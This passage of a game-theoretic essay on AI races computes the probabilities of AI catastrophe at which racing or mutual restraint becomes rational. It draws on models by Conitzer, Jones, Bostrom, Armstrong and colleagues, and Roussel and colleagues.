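In the original model, the same 20% probability of catastrophe produced an assurance game with a payoff of −164 for mutual racing. Now the second racer raises the total probability from 20% to 28%, which is enough to make holding back the dominant strategy. As long as both sides are rational and share these estimates, neither needs to trust the other or inspect its laboratories.

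### When the game is chicken

If a misaligned AI built by the loser is sure to cause a catastrophe, r is 1 and the harmony cutoff is about 8.7%. That is below the 10% at which racing stops paying against a restrained rival. Between the two, racing pays only if the other side holds back, and the game is chicken. At 9% the payoffs are:

| q = 9%, r = 1 (chicken) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
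| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −135.6, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −135.6 | −138.1, −138.1 |

A side that could convince its rival that it was going to race would win 10 points, since the rival's best reply would be to give way. The rival would lose 135.6 points by giving way and 2.5 more by racing too. Each side therefore has an incentive to commit to racing early and visibly, but if both do, they reach the worst outcome. Because the rival's two losses are so close, a small error in either side's estimates could change its best reply.

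The other regions with r = 1 are:

| q, with r = 1 | T (races alone) | P (both race) | S (holds back alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1.7 | −68.4 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 50 | −69.7 | −102 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | −20 | −187.6 | −160.8 | Harmony |

The assurance game no longer arises, because as the risk rises, a player loses the reason to race against a racing rival before losing the temptation to exploit a restrained one.

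### The order of the cutoffs

A more dangerous second racer also lowers q0, though not q1. In the running example, mutual racing is worth 0 when the total chance of catastrophe from the two racers is about 2.2%. As r rises, each AI must be safer to keep the total at that level.

| r | q0 | q1 | q2 | Games as q rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 10% | 100% | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, assurance |
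| 0.25 | 1.7% | 10% | 34.8% | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, assurance, harmony |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 10% | 17.4% | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, assurance, harmony |
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 8.7% | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, chicken, harmony |

When there is a deadlock, q0 is always the lowest cutoff. At q0, mutual racing is as good as mutual restraint, and both are better than holding back alone, so a side still wants to race against a racer. The other two cutoffs can come in either order, and here they switch when r is about 0.87. If losing meant a loss of more than about 82 points instead of 60, q2 would stay above q1 even with r = 1, and the game would not become chicken.

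Conitzer considers two extreme cases with simpler payoffs. Starting a process in which AI builds ever better AI is worth 1 to the side that starts it, and each process causes some expected damage to each side. If the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a deadlock at an expected damage of 1/4 per process, a prisoner's dilemma at 3/4 and harmony at 3/2. The game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony when the damage reaches 1, because the damage a side suffers from its own process then equals its gain, whatever the other side does. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, an expected damage of 3/2 gives the assurance game of the flammable house. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two cases.

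In the running example, the two replies change at different probabilities even when r is 1, because the prize depends on what the rival does. If all goes well, a side wins 100 points by racing alone but improves its position by only 80 by joining a race. Conitzer's players get the same benefit in both cases.

### What a second racer adds

A second racer could add danger in ways other than through the loser's AI. Two racers might cut more safety work than one, or their rivalry might start a war. The best reply depends on how the total probability of catastrophe with both racing compares with the probability if only the rival races. If the rival racing alone would bring a 5% risk, holding back is better only when the total with two racers exceeds about 13.3%. If the rival alone would bring a 20% risk, the total has to exceed about 27%.

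The total risk from two racers can be high enough to produce chicken even when each AI is fairly safe. If one racer brings a 5% risk and two bring 15%, racing alone is worth 50, holding back alone −102 and mutual racing −118, so each side does better to hold back if the other races. Abraham and colleagues note that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. With the numbers used earlier for their model, the second country would have to add 5.3 percentage points of risk before it did better by keeping to the baseline pace.

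The value of r depends partly on whether the first advanced AI can stop later ones. If it can, r is close to 0. The model of a halt assumes this, and Tan similarly expects the first AGI to give its owner dominance in every domain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They number the levels of capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They also argue that leads are hard to keep, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. If they are right, a second AI could be running soon after the first and, if misaligned, could do harm that the first could not prevent.

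An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could restore a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make control harder for anyone to keep. If they are right to doubt that coming first brings dominance, it matters less who wins, and q2 falls. With W = 50, L = 30 and r = 0.5, q2 would be 8.8% instead of 17.4%.

A second AI that can do harm still adds little risk if both systems fail for the same reason. The formula assumes that the loser's AI is misaligned with probability q even when the winner's is safe. If alignment is either easy for everyone or impossible for everyone, the loser's AI is safe whenever the winner's is, and the effective r is close to 0. This is Conitzer's case in which damage is not additive. That case seems more likely if both sides use similar methods than if one is much more careless.

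Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Competition also moves people and computing power away from safety, and makes it harder to act on a test that finds a system dangerous. Advocates of racing answer that researchers learn to align advanced systems largely by working with them, so a slower pace would also delay safety research.

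*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry that competition leads to unsafe development. In its game, the unsafe choice earns more in every round but builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe expect 59, and two who always play unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, so both playing unsafe is worse for them than both playing safe once the risk passes about 13%. But a player who falls behind and plays unsafe risks only its own payoff, so the experiment is weaker evidence about races in which one side's haste endangers everyone, including a rival that holds back.

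Applying this to the choice between S and P is also difficult, because a side that holds back makes its rival safer only if the rival notices and slows down. If the rival suspects a secret programme, it may cut as much safety work as it would in an open race, and the restrained side gains nothing by holding back. Joining the race would then add little to the risk, because the rival was already behaving as though it had a competitor.

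Rivalry may raise the risk of war, because a country that fears domination by a rival's AGI has a reason to attack before the rival gets it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add several dangers to nuclear stability, including AI that finds hidden submarines and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. A race would make these dangers worse by raising tension and leaving less time for negotiation. But the country falling behind has the strongest reason to attack, and a country that holds back alone would quickly fall behind. Two evenly matched racers might even be less likely to fight than a leader and a desperate follower. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. Danger from the ambiguous period would largely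 remain if one side held back, so it would cancel out of the comparison between racing and holding back, as the risk of misalignment does.

The case that racing against a racing rival adds some risk seems stronger than the case that it adds none, but the added risk has to be large to make holding back the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that most of the danger is already there if the rival races. Their illustrative payoffs give each side 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is the best reply to racing. They take no position on what a side should do if it is certain that its rival will race, partly because extinction could be much worse than their payoffs suggest. Instead, they argue against racing on the grounds that no rival is certain to race and that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

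### When holding back changes the rival's AI

A side that holds back can still work on safety and give the results to its rival, which improves S. If this work halved the risk from the rival's AI, then in the model of a halt with r = 0, holding back would be the better reply to a racer whenever the original risk was above 16%. At 20%, the restrained side would expect a payoff of −144, compared with −164 if it raced.

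AI Impacts gives a more detailed example, in which unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse AGI if it succeeds. A player who puts everything into safety gives up its even chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice. This result depends heavily on the carry-over, and the essay includes the objection that nobody knows whether a rival would use the research.

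A side's belief that it is more careful than its rival has the opposite effect, giving it an extra reason to race that Tan calls a "saviour premium". If a side thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has 20%, holding back still gives it −228, but racing gives −114 instead of −164, because it has an even chance of replacing its rival's AI with a safer one. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies. Both sides can hold this belief, although at most one can be right. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more strongly the belief pushes them to race.

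## How the cutoffs move with the values placed on each outcome

The running example uses W = 100, L = 60, D = 900 and M = 0. These values are only illustrative, and applying the cutoffs to a real race requires replacing them. The table below shows how the cutoffs change with these values, with r, the chance that a misaligned AI built by the loser causes a catastrophe when the winner's AI is safe, held at 0.5. "None" under q0 means the game is never a deadlock, and "none" under q2 means it is never harmony.

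| Values | q0 | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.5% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Catastrophe as bad as winning is good (D = 100) | 11.6% | 50% | none |
| Catastrophe 99 times as bad (D = 9,900) | 0.13% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Losing is worse (L = 300) | none | 10% | 50% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe (L = 900) | none | 10% | none |
| Winning is worth twice as much (W = 200) | 4.9% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
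| Winning and losing both matter half as much (W = 50, L = 30) | 0.7% | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| Restraint is worth something (M = 50) | none | 5% | 17.4% |
| M = 50, with a 3% risk of catastrophe under restraint | none | 7.85% | 17.4% |

Changing D moves every cutoff a long way. Suppose three governments all put the chance of catastrophe at 5% but choose different values of D. If D is 100, the game is a deadlock, and each side should prefer that both race rather than both hold back. If D is 900, it is a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 9,900, it is harmony, and neither side should race whatever the other does. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

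Raising L from 60 to 300 leaves q1 at 10%, because a side can't lose to a rival that holds back. It also removes the deadlock and raises q2 from 17.4% to 50%. Greater fear of losing therefore widens the range of probabilities that produce an assurance game, from 10% to 17.4% in the running example to 10% to 50% with the higher L. Harmony disappears once L passes about 567.

### The value of mutual restraint

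So far mutual restraint has been worth 0, which makes it the point from which the other outcomes are measured. But a halt might bring something good, such as continued use of today's AI or better relations with the rival. If M is 50, a lone racer gives up 50 points by breaking the agreement. Setting T equal to M gives

q1 = (W − M) / (W + D)

which is 50/1,000, or 5%. The deadlock disappears as soon as M exceeds 20, since 20 is what each side expects from a perfectly safe race between two equals. M has no effect on q2, because a side whose rival is racing cannot get M whatever it does.

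Restraint may also be dangerous. People who don't build advanced AI could still die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that such an AI might have prevented. Let z be the probability of a catastrophe under mutual restraint, and let q be the whole probability of catastrophe if one side races. Restraint is then worth (1 − z)M − zD, and the cutoff becomes

q1 = [W − M + z(M + D)] / (W + D)

With M = 50 and z = 3%, this gives 78.5/1,000, or 7.85%. Each percentage point of background risk raises q1 by 0.95 of a point, so for a side that worries about other dangers, what matters most is how much more dangerous the race would be than the halt. If z rises above about 3.2%, restraint is worth less than 20 and the deadlock returns.

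This assumes that a safe AI would remove the background risk. If people still faced the same 3% risk after a safe AI arrived, it would reduce R and T alike, and q1 would go back to 5%. Background risk is also a much better argument against a permanent halt than against a short pause, because a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 3% over thirty years but only 0.2% over two.

### Only ratios of differences matter

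When restraint was worth 0, the odds of catastrophe against success at the cutoff were W to D. With M in the formula they become

(W − M) to (M + D)

W − M is how much better winning is than restraint, and M + D is how much worse catastrophe is than restraint. The odds are the ratio of these two differences, so they don't change if 1,000 is added to every payoff or every payoff is multiplied by ten. With M = 50 the odds are 50 to 950, so catastrophe is nineteen times as far below restraint as winning is above it, compared with nine times when M = 0.

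A convenient scale follows from this. Put catastrophe at 0 and mutual restraint at 1, and call the value of winning on that scale u. Then

q1 = 1 − 1/u

In the running example, u is 1,000/900, or about 1.11, and q1 is 10%. If winning were twice as good as restraint on this scale, q1 would be 50%.

A government could find its u by asking what highest chance of catastrophe it would accept for an otherwise certain win, if the alternative were guaranteed mutual restraint. The answer is q1. The question is hard to answer honestly, and the government still needs reasons for choosing one answer over another. W and D summarise which gambles a decision-maker would take, so they can't simply be looked up.

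### Diminishing returns to wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) analyzes a closely related gamble, in which a planner with no rival decides whether to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but may kill everyone. The planner therefore chooses only between T and R. The planner's cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without the AI to welfare with it, or 1 − 1/u.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. At γ = 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Jones sets the value of staying alive from estimates of what Americans will pay for safety, which put a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption.

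Without AI, consumption in his model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, these are the largest one-time risks of extinction that the planner should accept:

| What successful AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

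Changing a single parameter moves the loss from catastrophe in the first row from less than twice the gain from success to about 52 times that gain, both measured from the status quo. Jones leans towards the cautious end because, with γ at 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

The second row shows that the promise of vast wealth from AI does not necessarily justify the danger. With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because people who are already fairly comfortable gain little from more consumption and must be alive to enjoy it.

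In a simpler version of the model, Jones lets the AI run for as long as the planner likes, at a fixed risk of extinction per year. The planner keeps running it as long as a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10, and the value of a year of life starts at 6, so the planner switches the AI on. With log utility, the planner runs it for 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 33%, and ends up with 55 times the consumption. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5 and the planner never starts, so an error of one percentage point in the yearly risk can reverse the log-utility answer. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

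A poor country could also have a higher q1 than a rich one, even if they agreed on everything else, because poor people have more to gain from growth. At γ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only two and a half times their own consumption. The average American should refuse a 2% yearly risk outright, but this person should run the AI for more than five years at that risk and accept a total risk of about 10%.

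Two of Jones's simplifications probably raise his cutoffs. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer.

### What a state gets from winning

A government in a race wants power and security as well as consumption, and the value it places on more of them may not fall off as quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on computer chips that could verify AI treaties, try to estimate how much a state would value winning. They set catastrophe at 0 and a treaty that both sides keep at 1. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put winning between 2 and 10, depending on the share it expected under the treaty. A state that expected half of everything could at most double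 its holdings by taking the rest, while one that expected a tenth could multiply them by ten. A state that wanted only to keep what it had would put winning near 1. Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 or less.

By the formula above, u = 1.5 gives a q1 of about 33%, and values of u from 2 to 10 give 50% to 90%. (The report prints the threshold as 1/u, but its inequality leads to 1 − 1/u. The two agree at u = 2, but at u = 10 the printed version gives 10% instead of 90%.) These cutoffs are much higher than the running example's 10%, mainly because this scale treats extinction as no worse than losing all of one's territory and resources. On the linear view, a state that expects a tenth of the world's resources under a treaty has nine times as much to win as to lose. Few governments would accept a 90% chance of killing their whole population to gain all of the world's resources,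 so the linear view is probably wrong for gambles like this.

Aarne and Petrie also value losing the race at 0, the same as catastrophe. They point out that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Correcting this would lower L, which in the running example would lower the cutoff for harmony.

The prize could also be smaller than racers imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring lasting domination, so they cut their illustrative payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. In the running example, such doubts correspond to the table row with W = 50 and L = 30, where every cutoff falls by about half.

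### Sharing a much larger prize

The value of restraint depends on what the two sides do while they hold back. If they develop AI together, slowly and safely, each might get most of what it would get by winning. Drexler (2024), *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that the prospect of a "Paretotopian" future, one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present, weakens the motive to seize a larger share of resources. When total resources are fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss, and moving from 50% to 90% of the total is tempting. If resources are about to grow a thousandfold, a side that keeps its 50% share becomes a thousand times richer, and the extra gain from taking 90% looks small by comparison.

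With Jones's numbers, q1 is lower if resources grow under restraint as well as under victory. Death is worth 0 and life at today's consumption is worth 6. With log utility and fixed resources, going from half of them to nine-tenths raises the value of life from 6 to about 6.6, so q1 is 8.9%. If resources grow a thousandfold in both cases, half is worth 12.9 and nine-tenths is worth 13.5, so q1 is 4.4%. With γ = 2, the same growth lowers q1 from 6.9% to less than 0.01%, because someone a thousand times richer gains almost nothing from a larger share.

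This holds only if restraint also brings the growth. If restraint means going without AI, M stays at 6 while W is 13.5, and with log utility q1 rises to about 56%. Thousandfold growth can therefore favor racing or restraint, depending on whether a careful joint project is available.

Drexler acknowledges limits to his argument. Log utility treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, whereas most people would care far more about the first. His case also depends on leaders treating the whole transformation as one decision, judged from where they stand today. If they make a long series of small decisions instead, each may look like a contest over shares. He accepts that some people want status, which is relative, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He maintains that a state could be safe beside a much richer one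 but leaves the full argument for elsewhere. Security is probably the main issue for the United States and China, since a government that felt sure of its safety would have much less reason to race.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

Going without advanced AI could also mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence might prevent. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will die without it.

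His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching lengthens the average life if (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when q is below about 97%. On the scale used above, u is 1,400/40, or 35. If the AI added only 20 years, u would be 1.5 and the cutoff would be 33%.

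The 97% figure depends on valuing a life of 1,400 years at 35 times a life of 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so for most people a doubled life must be worth less than twice as much. He allows for this with mildly diminishing returns, which would still leave the cutoff at about 93% if applied to undiscounted years. Impatience has a bigger effect, lowering the cutoff to about 44% if people value each year 3% less than the year before. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is consistent with this. If safety research makes no progress and people discount the future at that rate, it is best to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

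The assumption that restraint means never launching matters even more, because few people who call for restraint want it to last forever. Suppose instead that both sides agree to a ten-year halt, after which the AI is safe. A person with a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year has a 78% chance of surviving the halt and can expect about 1,100 more years of life in all. Restraint is then worth 1,100 and winning 1,400, so q1 is about 21%. If the AI still carried a 5% risk after the halt, q1 would be about 25%. Even under Bostrom's optimistic assumptions about medicine, the case for racing is much weaker when the alternative is a delay.

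His timing models support the same conclusion. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, people alive now do best to wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, more than nine years when it starts at 50%, and not at all when it starts at 5%. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong and be worth less than it seems. Research could move into secret military programmes, enforcement could require a repressive state, or computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended.

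In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is the kind of person early rejuvenation would help, but he thinks the race threatens his chances of reaching 65. A critic commenting on the paper's LessWrong version called its calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, because it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the calculation isolates one consideration that belongs in a fuller view, and that its standpoint is not one to adopt all things considered.

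These calculations for a single planner leave out how medical benefits affect a race. A cure for ageing would probably reach the losing country too. Suppose that any safe AI brings 200 extra points to both sides, whoever builds it. W rises from 100 to 300, and losing changes from a loss of 60 to a gain of 140. In the running example with r = 0.5, q1 rises from 10% to 25%, but q2 falls slightly, from 17.4% to 14.3%. The game is a deadlock up to 13.7% and chicken between 14.3% and 25%, where one country building AI is worth the risk but a second joining it is not. When the benefits are shared like this, the wish to save lives gives a country little reason to insist on building AI first, though it remains a strong reason to want someone to build it.

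### An immense future

Counting the whole reachable universe as part of the prize could make W as large as D, but the effect on q1 depends on whether M and D include the same future. If a halt were permanent and gave up the universe for good, someone who put the loss of the present world at 900 might value winning at 1,000,000, and q1 would be 99.9%. If the halt only postponed expansion, restraint would keep most of the future open and catastrophe would destroy it. Two sides that expected to share the universe equally would then each value winning at twice the value of restraint, and q1 would be 50% however large the universe was.

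The cutoff q1 would be lower still if sharing made the future better. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when more people share power, they gain more from trading with one another and are more likely to pay for things that they all value a little but none would buy alone. If a shared future were worth 80% as much to each side as a future it controlled completely, q1 would be 20%. The argument depends on the sides having some values in common, and Forethought accepts that they might not.

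Jones finds that caring more about the future can move the cutoff either way. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the future, because endless generations could be lost. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all those generations would live longer. The calculation depends on whether people could live longer without AI, and ordinary medicine will surely provide some of that gain.

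### Whose values count

The analysis so far assumes that each side has one set of values, but the people who decide whether to race may have quite different values from the people they decide for.

The cutoff is lower when the two sides' payoffs are added together. In the running example, a lone racer gains 100 if it succeeds and its rival loses 60, for a net gain of 40, while a catastrophe produces a combined loss of 1,800. Racing therefore benefits the pair only if the risk is below 40/1,840, or 2.2%, which is also the deadlock cutoff when r is 0. Between 2.2% and 10%, a side gains by racing against a restrained rival, but the two together lose. The cutoff would be lower still if we included people in other countries and those not yet born, who share the danger but have no say.

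The cutoff also differs between individuals. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life if it doesn't cause a catastrophe. Someone with 10 years left would gain expected years of life at any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that an old person may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild, and that some people have private reasons to hurry, such as profit or glory. Heads of state and heads of AI companies are often old or ambitious enough for these differences to affect their decisions.

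*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger ones. Better safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. For example, a leader with a personal cutoff of 20% who believes that racing carries a 30% risk will hold back as long as the rival does. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 15%, the leader races, and everyone else's risk from that leader's AI rises from zero to 15%.

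## When one side is ahead

The cutoffs so far apply when both sides have the same chance of winning. A leader and a laggard have different things to gain by racing, so one may want to hold back at a probability of catastrophe where the other still wants to race.

### Racing to the precipice

An early formal model of an AI race includes leaders and laggards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

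Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the laggard 0.3, because it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster would be 70%.

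Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it is weak, so the winner has skimped only if both teams are weak. A team that knows both capabilities skimps whenever the race is close, which happens more often. Having five teams instead of two also raises the risk when no team knows any capability, from zero to 60%.

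Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much more likely. When decisiveness is high, they also find that knowing both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. When it is low, knowing both is less dangerous, because a team that can't be sure of gaining much by cutting corners is less tempted to do so in a close race. In one of their examples, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

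Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs leave out two things that matter for the cutoffs. There is no payoff for mutual restraint, because no team can choose a world in which nobody builds the AI. Disaster also can't be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, because enmity stops at 1, where both are worth 0. If disaster were worth −9 instead, the same reasoning would let the leader choose a safety level ten times as high, up to the maximum. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 would then be enough for complete safety, instead of a 90% risk of disaster.

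### A race that a careful side can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − v, where v is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. At v = 1, the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, which can be much worse than defeat.

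Roussel and colleagues assume that if a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state can also win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. Their "moratorium" therefore works like the careful pace in the RAND model rather than a halt, in which nobody gets the AI.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

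1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. This is a logistic curve, which gives each state a 50% chance when the lead is zero and approaches 100% as the lead grows. With little uncertainty, even a small lead is nearly decisive. (σ is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 is a decisiveness of 10.)

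A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by

g = e^(0.15/σ)

The 0.15 is the safety the racing side gives up. At an uncertainty of 0.1, g is about 4.5, so racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises the odds of winning from even to 4.5 to 1, a chance of about 82%. At an uncertainty of 0.2, g is about 2.1 and the chance of winning is 68%.

### The cost of catastrophe at which equal states pause

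When two states are equal, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner takes everything, each state expects a payoff of 0.5 if both pause. If one breaks the pause, it wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, where C is the harm from catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If catastrophe is worse than that, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

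If a state pauses while its rival races, it has an 18% chance of winning safely and otherwise faces the danger of the rival's AI, so its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning but faces the 15% risk whoever wins, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 8.9, and above that a state does better to pause whatever its rival does.

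At an uncertainty of 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The second is much more sensitive to uncertainty. At an uncertainty of 0.05, it would be about 53, while the first would be only 2.2 and could never exceed 2.3. Two equal states that put C above 2.3 can therefore keep a mutual pause however well they understand the technology. But if they are already racing, a better understanding of how to build superintelligence makes it much harder for either to stop first.

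For states that are not equal, let k be the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. It prefers to pause against a pausing rival when

C > vk(1 − 1/g) / 0.15 − 1

and against a racing rival when

C > 0.85vk(g − 1) / 0.15 − 1

Applying both formulas to the leader and the laggard gives Roussel and colleagues' four thresholds. The laggard has the larger k, so both of its thresholds are higher. Racing is worth more to a state that would probably lose if it didn't race.

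### Safe harmony, trust, preemption and subversion

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are equilibria. In preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. In trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. In safe harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

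The table shows how the thresholds change with the lead, at an uncertainty of 0.1 and with a winner who takes everything:

| Lead | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium | Mutual racing is an equilibrium | Between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C above 1.6 | C below 8.9 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | C above 2.8 | C below 4.3 | Trust |
| 0.2 | 88% | C above 3.6 | C below 1.4 | Subversion |

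The figures in the third column depend on the laggard, which is more tempted to break a pause. Those in the fourth depend on the leader, which is the first to stop racing against a rival that races. A larger lead therefore makes a pause harder to keep when both states think catastrophe only moderately bad, but makes a race easier to escape when they think it very bad. At a lead of 0.1 and a C of 6, for example, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would race if the leader did, but because the leader pauses, it does better to pause too. This counts as safe harmony, but it is weaker than the usual kind, in which both sides hold back whatever the other does.

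Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, mutual racing is an equilibrium over the widest range of C at exact parity, but mutual pausing is usually an equilibrium there too. Racing is the *only* equilibrium over the widest range when the leader has about a 79% chance of winning, where preemption lasts until C reaches 3.1. These results complicate their claim that preemption is dominant near parity, where they say the temptation to sprint is greatest. A moderate lead is the worst case for a treaty, because the laggard is far enough behind to want to cheat and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore the cheating.

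They also argue that states' estimates of C are rising, citing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit. This is evidence that more people are worried, but it can't show whether they now think a catastrophe would be worse or more likely, and the model allows only C to change.

### Turning costs into probabilities

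To compare these results with the cutoffs in the rest of the analysis, fix C and let the probability of catastrophe vary. Replacing 0.15 with q in the two formulas, while leaving the speed factor g unchanged, gives the probability above which a state won't break a mutual pause:

q = vk(1 − 1/g) / (C + 1)

Against a racing rival, a state pauses when the odds of catastrophe, q/(1 − q), exceed

vk(g − 1) / (C + 1)

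When C, the ratio of catastrophe to victory, is 9 as in the running example and g is still 4.5, the cutoffs q1 and q2 for equal states and a winner who takes everything are about 3.9% and 14.8%. In the model of a halt, when only the winner's AI could cause a catastrophe, q1 was 10% and q2 was 100%.

The first cutoff is lower because, as in the RAND model, a state that keeps the agreement can still win. Cheating raises a state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, to 82%. That gain is about 39% of the cheater's total chance, so the cutoff is about 39% of 10%. If a pausing state could never win, the formula would give 10%.

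The second cutoff is below 100% for the same reason. A state that pauses while the other races still wins 18% of the time, and those wins are safe. At the cutoff of 14.8%, pausing alone reduces the total chance of catastrophe to 12.1%.

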